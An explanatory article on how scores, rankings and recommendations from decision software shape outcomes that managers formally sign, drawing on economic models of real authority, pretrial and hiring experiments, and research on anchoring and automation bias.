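# Formal authority and material influence: how rankings and predictions shape decisions that managers sign

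## Who signs, who shapes the outcome, and how to tell

Many organisations give their managers software that scores, ranks or predicts. An insurer's model may estimate what a claim will cost, and a hiring tool may order applicants by their fit with a job. A person usually still has to sign the decision to make it valid, and can formally refuse whatever the software proposes. But managers who sign differ in how much they shape the outcome. One weighs each case afresh and uses the score as a check, another follows the score without opening the file, and a third never learns which cases the software removed. Lawmakers have begun to address this difference. California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, and requires human oversight where such systems assist (ITPro, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*).

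In a hypothetical example from an article on the trade site Chief Talent Officer, 600 people apply for one job. A screening tool ranks them all, marks 450 as weak matches and removes those from the hiring manager's queue. The manager reviews the remaining 150, interviews eight and signs an offer to one. This kind of filtering is fairly common. The article cites a 2022 survey by SHRM, a professional body for human resources, in which 64% of HR professionals said their automation or AI tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants.

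### Authority, influence and kinds of output

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, including the right to refuse a recommendation. The hiring manager has this right, and her sign-off, the formal act that makes a decision valid, turns a preference into a job offer. The tool has no such right. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a consequential decision. This permission attaches to particular actions, so a person may be allowed to recommend but not to approve. The paper is about research teams, but its definition also applies to management. For the job opening, somebody presumably had the right to reject the 450 applicants, perhaps the manager herself, but nobody exercised it applicant by applicant.

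Material influence needs no right at all. An output has it when a different output would have changed the decision or its likelihood. Consider the applicant in 151st place. Had the tool put her in 149th, the manager would have seen her application, and her chance of the job would have risen from nothing to something. The ranking therefore had material influence on her case even if she would probably have lost out anyway. (Statutes that regulate such tools have their own definitions, and economists use a third term, real authority, for effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right.)

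Zheng and colleagues also distinguish formal authority from effective influence, and add that an actor who controls which options appear can shape a decision without any power to approve it. They count a human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or escalate it. Their framework is conceptual and has no data behind it. In the hiring case, the manager can meet these conditions for the 150 applicants in her queue, but not for the 450 the tool removed unless she has a way to look at them.

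The tool's output can take several forms, which differ in how much the manager has to do before anything happens to an applicant.

| Output | In the hiring case | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score | An applicant gets 82 out of 100 | Nothing happens to the applicant |
| Ranking | The applicant stands 40th of 600 | The applicant keeps that place in the queue |
| Recommendation | The tool proposes an interview | No interview takes place |
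| Filter | 450 applicants leave the queue | They stay out |
| Default | The system schedules a rejection email | The email goes out |

A single model can produce all five. The 600 scores become a ranking once the software sorts them, and the ranking becomes a filter once somebody sets a threshold, the score or rank at which a case gets different treatment. The article in Chief Talent Officer places these arrangements on its own scale, from "assist" (drafting a job description) through "inform" and "recommend" to "determine", where the output takes effect unless a person steps in. The article acknowledges that the scale is not a validated instrument. The scale is useful for describing how an employer has configured a tool, but the configuration may not show how much the tool influences decisions. For example, a bare score determines every decision if the manager always follows it. An automatic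 rejection has little influence if a recruiter rereads every rejected file the same afternoon and often reverses the result.

### The counterfactual test

The definition of material influence also provides a test for it, which is whether the decision would change if the output changed and the rest of the case stayed the same. Suppose an applicant's score is 58 instead of 82, with the same CV, vacancy and manager. If the manager would have invited her at 82 but turned her down at 58, the score had material influence. If the manager would have invited her at either score, it had none in that case, however prominently it was displayed.

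Nobody can run this test directly on a past decision, because the manager saw only one of the two scores. People usually look instead at how often the manager agreed with the tool, but even near-total agreement doesn't show that the tool determined the decisions. The manager may have followed the tool, or the score and the manager's own judgment may have rested on the same facts. For example, the tool may give low scores to everyone without a required licence, when the manager would have rejected those people anyway.

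A manager can agree with a tool far more often than the tool changes her decisions. Suppose the tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 100 applicants, and the manager's decision matches it for 97. Suppose also that without the tool she would have reached the same answer as the tool for 85. If the tool never turned agreement into disagreement, it changed 12 decisions. But a manager who distrusts the tool may react against it, so 12 is only the net change. Since only three disagreements remain at the end, at most three can have started as agreements. If all three did, the tool changed 18 decisions, 15 towards its own answer and three away from it, so the true number is between 12 and 18. If she would have matched the tool for 97 applicants without its help, the net change would be zero, but the recorded agreement would still be 97%.

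The whole calculation rests on the 85, and an ordinary decision log does not contain it.

### Agreement, overrides and the weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendation, here 97%. The override rate is the share that depart from it, here 3%. When recommendations are yes-or-no, the two rates always add up to 100%. Any system that stores the recommendation next to the decision can produce both, but neither accounts for what the manager would have decided without the tool. A low override rate is equally consistent with a manager who never opens the file and an expert who checks everything and finds the tool right.

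Filters also make the override rate harder to interpret, because it depends on which decisions are counted. If the manager overrides the tool on 15 of the 150 applicants she reviews, her override rate is 10%, but it falls to 2.5% if all 600 applicants are counted. Neither figure measures how often she would have reinstated one of the other 450, because she never reviewed them.

Where the output is a number, researchers have a finer measure, the weight of advice:

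weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the manager first rates an applicant at 60, then sees the tool's score of 80 and settles on 75. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first rating and the tool's score, so the weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. The weight would be zero if she had kept her own rating and one if she had adopted the tool's. Equivalently, her final rating is a quarter of her own 60 plus three quarters of the tool's 80.

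Weight of advice measures how far someone moved toward the model's prediction, which closeness to the model alone cannot show. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked online participants to price New York apartments with a model's help. They pointed out that a participant whose final price is near the model's may have started far off and moved a long way, or started close and not moved at all. The final distance from the model is the same in both cases, but the weight of advice is high in the first and low in the second.

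*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about computer aids in pathology, cites a rule of thumb from research on advice that giving advice about 50% weight is generally rational when it is well meant and independent of one's own first estimate. The paper also cautions that the measure has limits. Independence is hard to achieve in hiring, where the tool and the manager often read the same CV, and a tool with a proven record of better predictions would deserve more than 50%. The weight of 0.75 above therefore does not prove undue deference.

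The ratio can also fall below zero or rise above one, and it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026). A manager who starts at 79, sees 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 3, though her three-point movement may have had nothing to do with the tool. If she starts at exactly 80, the formula divides by zero; Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out of their averages. They also used absolute distances, which ignore the direction of movement. Someone who goes from 60 to 50 after seeing an 80 has moved away from the advice and gets a weight of −0.5 under the signed formula. With absolute distances she gets +0.5, the same as someone who moved halfway towards the advice.

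A larger problem with using the weight of advice to find material influence is that it measures how far an estimate moves, not whether the decision changes. If the manager invites everyone she rates at 70 or above to interview, her move from 60 to 75 changes the outcome. With a cutoff of 50 or 80, the same move, with the same weight of 0.75, changes nothing. A small move can also change the outcome. If the cutoff is 70, moving from 69 to 71 after seeing an 80 gets the applicant an interview, though the weight is only 0.18.

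Finally, the measure requires a first estimate that the tool has not already influenced. In a pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants priced one apartment, saw the model's prediction, revised their price, and went on to the next. People who saw a simple model with visible workings began to give initial prices closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned its rules from earlier apartments. For the main experiment, with 1,000 recruits, the researchers therefore collected all twelve initial prices before mentioning a model. An employer can do the same in a trial, but it is much harder with a manager who has used the same tool every week for two years, because the tool may already have influenced much of the manager's "unaided" view of an applicant.

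### Experiments and near-identical cases

A more reliable way to fill in the missing comparison is to choose at random which cases are decided with the output shown and which without it. The two groups of cases will then be alike on average, so any difference in decisions larger than chance would produce comes from the display. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind in a courtroom in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the first hearing, where a judge decides whether an arrested person may go free before trial and on what terms. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case. It gives a six-point score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, together with an overall recommendation. The judge received the printout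 only when the case number ended in an even digit.

In the preliminary data, covering 1,891 cases, higher scores went with harsher decisions whether or not the judge had seen the scores. Some overlap between the scores and the decisions is unsurprising, because the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about criminal history from the prosecutor. The judge released people on a signed promise to return, with no cash bail, in 705 of 943 cases (74.8%) without the printout and 705 of 948 (74.4%) with it. An auditor who had only the second group to look at would have found the judge broadly in step with the tool, and could easily have concluded that the tool shaped the decisions when it had little effect on them.

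An average can stay nearly flat even when a prediction influences decisions in both directions. In percentages calculated from the trial's table of decisions, the share of women released on a signed promise rose from 79.1% to 83.8% when the judge had the printout, while the share of men fell from 73.6% to 71.8%. Imai and colleagues call their evidence of such differences only suggestive, and it comes from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial in one county. Still, it is a reason to read "little overall effect" as a description of the total, which doesn't show whether the printout changed any single decision.

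In *Man and machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre (2026) similarly concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That finding may not hold for hiring, because a judge hears one case at a time, with lawyers who may supply facts the tool lacks, while the manager has 600 files and a list that someone else's software has already shortened.

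An output can also change decisions without improving them. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) used their own randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool to compare decisions made by a human alone, a human with recommendations and an algorithm alone. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with an algorithm made them worse.

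One weakness of randomised display is that people can learn from the scores they see. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) argues that experiments of this kind have historically ignored how people adapt as they see more of an algorithm. A judge who studies the scores in half the cases might start to apply the scores' logic to the other half, and the measured difference would shrink while the real influence grew. Imai and colleagues assumed that showing the score in one case did not affect decisions in others, and reported some evidence for this, but the assumption looks less safe the longer a tool stays in use.

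The other weakness is that the design compares an output with no output, while the counterfactual test requires comparing it with a different output. A practical way to test a filter is to change its output. An employer could return 30 of the 450 removed applicants to the queue, chosen at random and unmarked, and count how many the manager chooses to interview.

If an employer will not experiment, its thresholds may provide some of the same evidence. Suppose the tool labels everyone who scores below 70 a weak match but leaves them all in the queue. Applicants who score 69 and 70 are almost the same in everything the tool measures, but only those on 69 get the label. If, over many vacancies, managers interview 12% of the people just above the threshold and 4% of those just below it (the figures are invented), the label probably accounts for most of the eight-point gap. Economists call this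 method a regression discontinuity design. It comes close to the test as stated, because the output changes while the case stays almost the same.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the threshold works only if nobody raises favoured applicants' scores to get them over it, and if nothing else changes at 70, such as a second tool taking over there. A single vacancy has too few applicants near the threshold to show anything. The result measures the label's effect on someone who scored 69, but gives very little information about someone who scored 30, whom the manager might have rejected under any label. If the threshold controls a filter instead of a label, nobody below it gets an interview, and the interview rate just above it is a fair estimate of the chance of an interview that people just below it lost.

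### How common the tools are

The widest count of such software is *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It draws on a survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to the OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The OECD's *AI and work* page reports that 76% of US managers have firms that provide ten or more of the 15 tools on the survey's list, whereas European firms most often provide three to five.

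The definition behind these percentages is very broad. It covers any technology that fully or partly automates a task managers used to do, whether or not it uses AI, and even the collection of data about workers that nobody goes on to process. Software that draws up the shift rota counts as much as software that identifies poor performers for sanction. The OECD attributes its high totals to this breadth. The categories closest to a consequential judgement are rarer, at least outside the United States. Evaluation tools of any kind reach 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance, and 23% reported tools that reward good performance. None of the 15 tools selects among job applicants, so the firm with the 600 applications could use its screening software daily and still not count as an adopter.

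The survey also did not test for material influence, since managers can have a tool and ignore it. It recorded managers' own impressions. About 60% thought the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy, which seems at odds with the idea that software is taking the choice away. Managers who felt they decided more freely may be right, or they may not have noticed what the tool had already determined before they began. Among those who use the tools, the most common concern was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, raised by 28%, while 27% said they could not follow the tool's logic.

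## Why a manager can rationally leave the choice to a model

People with the right to decide relied on advisers who knew more than they did long before software gave advice. Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote about bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, compared a ruler facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. He thought it made little difference whether the ruler was a king, a parliament or a whole people. Frederick the Great of Prussia decreed the abolition of serfdom, but his officials ignored the decrees and they came to nothing. Weber thought an absolute monarch was weaker against his officials than a constitutional one, because he had only those officials to inform him and lacked the public criticism of the administration that a constitutional king could learn from.

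In their 1958 book *Organizations*, the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described a more everyday form of this dependence, which they called uncertainty absorption. Somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. A sales forecast, for example, may reach the board as one number, with none of the doubts of the people who made it. *Organized Futures. On the Ambiguity of the Digital Absorption of Uncertainty* applies the concept to digital systems. A hiring score is a clear example. An applicant's score of 82 out of 100 doesn't show the gap in her CV or how the model treated it. The manager can accept or distrust the score, but can't correct it without going back to the applicant's file.

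Going back to the file takes time. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) worked out how much effort a rational superior will put into informing herself, and how putting in little effort affects her control over decisions.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

In the model, a principal holds formal authority, and an agent looks for projects and proposes them to her. A project could be a supplier to use or a person to hire. At first all the candidate projects look alike to both of them, and at least one is bad enough that neither would choose blindly. Each can investigate, and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E, at a personal cost g(E) that rises more and more steeply as E increases, and the agent succeeds with probability e.

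If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between zero and one and measures congruence, or how well his preferences match hers. In the simplest version of the model it is the probability that they have the same favourite. If neither is informed, nothing happens and both get zero. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

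EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases she has studied herself, the second covers those where she depends on the agent, and the third is the cost of her effort.

An uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because her alternatives are worse. Suppose an office manager has to choose one of four suppliers and has not had time to study them. One would be worth 1 to her, one would be worth 0, and the other two would be worth −3 each. Picking at random gives her −1.25 on average, and doing nothing gives her 0. Her subordinate has studied all four and proposes one. He would never propose either of the bad ones, and there is a 60% chance that his favourite is also hers, so approving his proposal gives her 0.6 on average. She has the right to refuse, but would be worse off on average if she did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the subordinate has real authority without formal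 authority.

The argument assumes that the subordinate's favourite is never worse for the manager than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who might favour a harmful project but can prove facts about what he proposes. The principal can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. So even a manager who knows nothing about a case can make some use of her right of refusal, for instance by rejecting any recommended applicant whose record lacks proof of a required licence. If a model gives her only a score, she has no such proof to check.

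How much the principal investigates depends on what her own knowledge would add. Being informed gives her B, while being uninformed gives her αeB on average, since the agent has a proposal only with probability e. She keeps investigating until the difference between the two equals the cost of a little more effort:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side shrinks as α or e rises, so a better-informed or better-aligned agent leads her to investigate less.

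### A tool in the subordinate's place

Suppose that software makes the proposals and has a usable answer with a fixed probability e. Let B be 1 and the cost of the manager's attention be E²/2. The marginal cost is then E, and the condition becomes E = 1 − αe. The table compares a weak tool with a strong one, then doubles the cost of attention to E².

| | α | e | Manager informed (E) | Tool settles | No decision | Manager's payoff |
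|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tool | 0.6 | 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.55 |
| Strong tool | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 73% | 8% | 0.83 |
| Strong tool, attention costs twice as much | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.82 |

The tool settles a case when it has an answer and the manager does not, which has probability (1 − E)e. The weak tool settles 15% of cases (0.30 × 0.5). The strong tool settles 73% and leaves the manager much better off. If a company rule forced her to keep informing herself in 70% of cases, her payoff with the strong tool would drop from 0.83 to about 0.70, because the extra effort would mostly confirm the tool's proposals. But this payoff includes only the manager's own gains and the time she spends, not what a rejected applicant loses through a careless decision or any value in having a person look at the case.

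The quadratic cost, E²/2, is a simplification. Under it, a manager with no tool would inform herself in every case, at a cost of 0.5. Aghion and Tirole rule this out by assuming that the marginal cost of effort grows without limit as E approaches 1, so nobody can be sure of learning everything. The percentages illustrate the direction of the effect, not its size in any real office.

The example also shows how often an employer would record a rational manager overriding the tool. If α is the probability that the manager and the tool favour the same option, she would override 28% of the weak tool's recommendations and about 2% of the strong tool's. Part of that drop comes from better recommendations, since she would override only 7% of the strong tool's recommendations if she still informed herself in 70% of cases. The rest comes from her informing herself less often. Aghion and Tirole suggest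 counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that the count needs correcting because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. Something similar could happen with a tool trained on the manager's past approvals.

So far the manager has chosen her effort without knowing whether the tool has an answer. In practice she often sees the output first, then decides whether to open the file. Aghion and Tirole also analyze this order, which gives her even less reason to look. Once she knows there is a proposal, only the risk of a mismatch matters, and the condition becomes (1 − α)B = g′(E). She then informs herself about 10% of the strong tool's proposals instead of 19%, and about 40% of the weak tool's instead of 70%.

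### Overload, urgency and several superiors

A tool can gain real authority without improving. Suppose the manager who used the weak tool for one queue of cases now has ten such queues, each with its own weak tool, and the burden on her depends on the total attention she gives them. In Aghion and Tirole's version of this problem, she divides the same total effort among the queues. Her chance of being informed about any one case falls from 70% to 7%, and the share of cases the tools settle rises from 15% to almost 47%. The same share of cases ends with no decision, because neither she nor the tool has an answer.

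*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a set of slides, applies the same reasoning to machines. It divides situations between human oversight and machine authority, and considers what happens if human judgement gets worse as one person monitors more situations. A paper with the same title concludes that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded manager does this too, and doing so makes the best use of her time.

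Urgency has a similar effect. In this part of the model the project earns money only once it starts, and only until some later date when it becomes obsolete, so every day of investigation costs a day of earnings. If interest is negligible, the manager approves at once when

α/(1 − α) ≥ rate of finding out × time left

Suppose a pricing tool proposes a discount, and a manager who studied it would initially find the best price at a rate of 0.2 a day. With α at 0.9, the left side is 9. If the offer will be useful for 30 days, the right side is 6, so she signs without checking. If it will be useful for 60 days, the right side is 12, so she investigates first. With α at 0.6, the left side is 1.5, so she would investigate in both cases.

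Adding a second approver may reduce scrutiny. Suppose two managers share the benefit of a decision equally, and either can inform the other. Each would do all of her own reading for only half the gain, so each hopes the other will do it. With the weak tool, each would have a 26% chance of being informed through her own reading. The chance that at least one is informed would be 45%, compared with 70% for a single manager, and the tool's share of decisions would rise from 15% to 27%.

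However, this result depends on how the cost of effort rises. Aghion and Tirole show that if it rises steeply enough, several part-time monitors can learn more between them than one could alone. They also consider superiors who want different things, such as a marketing division and a manufacturing division with authority over the same project. Disagreement may reduce the subordinate's real authority by leading each superior to investigate more and veto more often, or increase it by letting the subordinate play one off against the other.

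### Whose interests α measures

A tool differs from a subordinate in ways that change some of the results of Aghion and Tirole's model. They were largely interested in initiative. Their agent gets a private benefit, perhaps an easier job or a better career, when his favourite project goes ahead, and he puts less effort into finding projects if his superior often overrules him. A superior who leaves him alone loses some control, but he works harder. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm always does best with its managers somewhat overloaded, because a busy manager can't interfere much.

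Software gets no private benefit from the choice, and its chance of having an answer, e, does not fall when a manager overrules it. Overloading the manager therefore does not increase initiative, so that reason for doing it deliberately disappears. A firm should stop giving a manager more queues once the next one is no longer worth the attention it takes. The people who maintain the tool may still respond as subordinates do. For example, a data team might put less work into its warnings if managers routinely dismiss them.

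The meaning of α also becomes less clear. With a human agent, it measures how well two people's preferences match. A tool has no preferences, so α has to describe the match between what the manager wants and what the tool's output favours. That may depend on the developers' training objective, the vendor's interests or head office's settings. For example, a hiring model trained to predict who will stay for two years may favour dependable applicants over an exceptional one who would leave after 18 months. The vendor's interests may differ from the customer's. Head office might set a pricing tool to protect profit margins while the branch manager's bonus depends on sales. In that case, α could be low for the manager and high for the company, and the company might prefer that she approve the tool's prices without checking them.

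The manager also has to estimate α, whereas in the model it is known. Suppose she believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.6, and e is 0.9. She informs herself in 19% of cases and expects a payoff of 0.83, but gets about 0.61. If she had known the true value, she would have informed herself in 46% of cases and received about 0.65. She may be slow to discover the mistake, because she can compare the tool's choice with her own only in the cases she has studied.

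She also can't always tell when the tool is informed. Aghion and Tirole set up their payoffs so that an uninformed agent prefers to admit it, because a blind recommendation could hurt him too. But a scoring model typically produces a number for every applicant, even one unlike anyone in its training data, and that number may look like any other. The model's e then mixes real information with guesses, and the argument for approving an informed proposal doesn't apply to guesses.

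Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, changed the division of labour in a way that fits many tools better. In their model, the agent finds an idea and the principal investigates only how good it is. An uninformed principal still approves, because ideas are worth having on average. How hard she investigates depends on how much she expects to lose from the bad ones. Suppose 80% of a tool's proposals gain her 1 and the other 20% lose her 1. With the same quadratic cost as before, she finds out the value of a proposal 20% of the time. If the bad proposals lose her 3, she does so 60% of the time, even though the tool is right just as often. A rational manager might therefore closely check a tool that recommends dismissals and rarely check an equally accurate one that orders stationery.

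Orzach and Quist disagree with Aghion and Tirole mainly about motivation. A superior who investigates can also reject ideas that would have been bad for the agent, which can make the agent's work more worthwhile. Their example is Steve Jobs at Apple, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. His designers often described his interventions as motivating. The example may be relevant to the people who build software, though not to the software itself.

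### Why a firm may keep a less informed human in charge

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a firm, the principal, that chooses whether a human agent or an AI has the final say. One of their examples is a hiring manager, who may see qualities in an applicant that a CV does not show but may also want to discriminate by race or gender.

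The letter E now stands for the probability that the AI has an answer, which costs the firm no further effort. Whenever the AI has an answer, it is the one the firm prefers. The manager finds her own favourite with probability e, at a cost in effort. Her favourite is worth b to her and αB to the firm, while the AI's choice is worth βb to her. Whichever of the two has the final say uses its own answer if it has one and otherwise accepts the other's. The firm's payoff is

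eαB + (1 − e)EB if the manager decides

EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI decides

If the manager's effort e were fixed, the firm would give the AI the final say, because α is at most 1. But her effort depends on who decides. When she has the final say, she can always act on what she finds, so the marginal value of her effort is (1 − βE)b. When the AI decides, her findings matter only if it has no answer, and the marginal value drops to (1 − E)b. She then has less reason to make an effort, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as the human falling "asleep at the wheel".

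Suppose the AI has an answer 80% of the time, with α = 0.9, β = 0.5, B = 1, b = 0.6 and an effort cost of e²/2. The manager finds an answer 36% of the time if she has the final say and 12% of the time if the AI has it. The firm gets 0.84 when she decides and 0.82 when the AI does, so it should leave the decision to her even though she has an answer less than half as often as the AI. She sometimes replaces the firm's preferred choice with her own, but her extra effort reduces the cases where neither she nor the AI has an answer from about 18% to 13%. Without the AI, the firm would get only 0.54.

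The advantage of keeping the manager in charge is small, and a modest improvement in the AI eliminates it. If the AI has an answer 90% of the time, the firm gets about 0.905 by letting it decide and 0.900 by keeping the manager in charge. Athey and colleagues show that once E is at least as large as α, the AI should always have the final say. Keeping the manager in charge also helps only if she can learn things for herself and will make the effort when her findings count. If she signs whatever the AI proposes regardless of who has formal authority, the firm gains nothing from leaving that authority with her.

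By the same reasoning, Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may want a worse AI than it could have. A more capable AI reduces the manager's effort, and if her effort falls fast enough, the firm loses more than it gains. They call an AI "unreliable" when it has the final say but the firm keeps its performance below what is technically possible so that people stay alert for the cases it misses. They call an AI "antagonistic" when the manager has the final say and the firm biases the AI towards choices she dislikes so that she works harder to avoid having to use them.

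Both proposals depend on how strongly people respond to incentives, and the paper has no data on this. A biased AI would also do harm whenever the manager failed to find an alternative, and the model includes that harm only as far as it affects the firm or the manager. The paper's more practical message is that a firm can't judge a tool by its accuracy alone if the tool also changes how hard people work. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey says the paper responds to a realisation that organisations have to motivate people differently when AI does part of their jobs.

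Few studies have examined how firms divide authority between people and AI in practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred work with AI and found that only 14 had direct evidence on the allocation of decision authority.

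## Anchoring and automation bias: how a score changes a manager's judgement

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior gives up control by not reading the file. But even a manager who reads every page can end up closer to the tool's answer than the evidence justifies, because she saw the score first.

Psychologists call this pull anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a numbered wheel in front of participants and asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. They then asked for the percentage itself. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although they thought the wheel was random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

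Unlike the wheel, a hiring score may contain real information about the applicant, so it can be sensible for a manager to adjust their judgement towards it. The manager may also have other reasons for following it.

### Four explanations for one signature

Suppose an applicant has a four-year gap in his CV, and the manager would have rejected him if she had read his file without a scoring tool. The tool scores him 82 out of 100 and recommends an interview, and she signs the invitation. There are at least four possible explanations for her decision.

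| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | She read the file but adjusted too little from 82 | A number she knows to be random also moves her rating |
| Automation bias | She relied on the software in place of other evidence | The same advice moves her less when it comes from a colleague |
| Rational updating | She had good grounds to think the tool knew more than she did | She follows it less after learning that its record is poor |
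| Avoiding blame | She still thought him unsuitable, but signed | Her private rating stays low, and she rejects him if nobody will hold it against her |

The decision log is the same in all four cases, and more than one explanation can be true at once. Automation bias means following an automated output despite conflicting evidence, or without looking for other evidence. However, leaving a file unopened is a bias only if reading it would have been worth the effort.

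Fear of blame can lead a manager to sign a decision she disagrees with, so a score can change her decision without changing her opinion of the applicant. Suppose she expects three times as much criticism for wrongly overriding the tool as for wrongly following it. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the tool is wrong, her expected criticism is 0.7 for following it and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for overriding it, so she signs. She will override the tool only when she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong.

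Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express the difference between anchoring and rational updating as a formula. Adapted to the hiring case, it is

odds that the applicant is suitable = (file)^a × (output)^b × (prior)^c

The prior is the odds that he is suitable, before the manager has seen anything about him. The file term is the probability of seeing such a file if he is suitable, divided by the probability if he is not. The output term is the same ratio for the tool's recommendation. An ideal reasoner sets all three exponents to 1. If b is above 1, the manager is anchoring on the output. If c is above 1, she is giving too much weight to her initial belief, which is confirmation bias.

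Suppose the prior odds are even, and the tool recommends 75% of suitable applicants and 25% of unsuitable ones, so its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the file, with its gap, has a ratio of 1/2, the odds are 1.5, or a 60% chance that he is suitable. The manager should invite him even though she would have rejected him on the file alone. If the file is worse and has a ratio of 1/5, the odds are 0.6, or about 38%, and she should reject him. A manager with b = 2 would square the recommendation's ratio, get odds of 9/5, or about 64%, and invite him anyway.

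The formula assumes that the file and the output are separate pieces of evidence. If both come from the same CV, even b = 1 gives the output too much weight.

### Choosing between equal candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow recommendations that favour one race. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 US adults recruited online, most of whom were not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of these were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and separate raters had judged their work histories similar in quality. The fifth CV was for a different occupation, and the researchers dropped any decision in which a participant chose it.

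Participants therefore had to decide, in effect, which of the four qualified candidates to leave out. Each participant first chose without recommendations, then completed three more rounds in random order. In one round, simulated AI recommendations favoured neither group. In another, they moderately favoured one group, and in the third, they included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate bias either matched or reversed preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models.

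For high-status jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, participants chose both white candidates 49% of the time, whether they saw neutral recommendations or none. That rose to 75% when the recommendations were moderately biased towards white candidates and 90% when they were severely biased. When the bias was in the opposite direction, it fell to 25% and 9%. With moderate bias, the rate at which participants favoured white candidates did not differ significantly from the AI's.

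The effects are large, but the candidates were about equally qualified, so the results don't show that people ignored good evidence. The file term in the formula was close to 1, so the output would determine the choice for any b above zero. An ideal reasoner who thought the tool slightly better than a coin toss would also have followed it. The result is still troubling for an employer, because a small bias in the tool can become a large difference in who gets an interview, at least among applicants the manager can't otherwise tell apart.

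The participants' opinions of the tool are better evidence that they were doing something other than rational updating. When the tool severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, people who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose both white candidates than they were without recommendations. They may have been influenced by advice they didn't believe in, although they gave these ratings after the task and the analysis was exploratory. Hiring experience did not predict who followed the tool.

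### Recruiters with better and worse tools

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which applicants were good enough. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without a tool or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 more without feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

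Without a tool, recruiters were correct about 72% of the time. The third column below is an estimate of how often they would have agreed with the tool without seeing its output. It is calculated from the 72% figure and the tool's accuracy, assuming that the recruiters' mistakes and the tool's were unrelated. The other figures come from Dell'Acqua's regressions.

| Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Agreement expected without seeing them | Time per application |
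|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 61% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 66% | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 72% | 19 seconds |

On this estimate, the two better tools raised agreement by roughly 8 and 13 percentage points, much less than one might infer from the raw follow rates. Recruiters agreed with the 75% tool less often than expected by chance. They may have reacted against it, or the tool may have made its mistakes on applicants who were easy for recruiters to judge.

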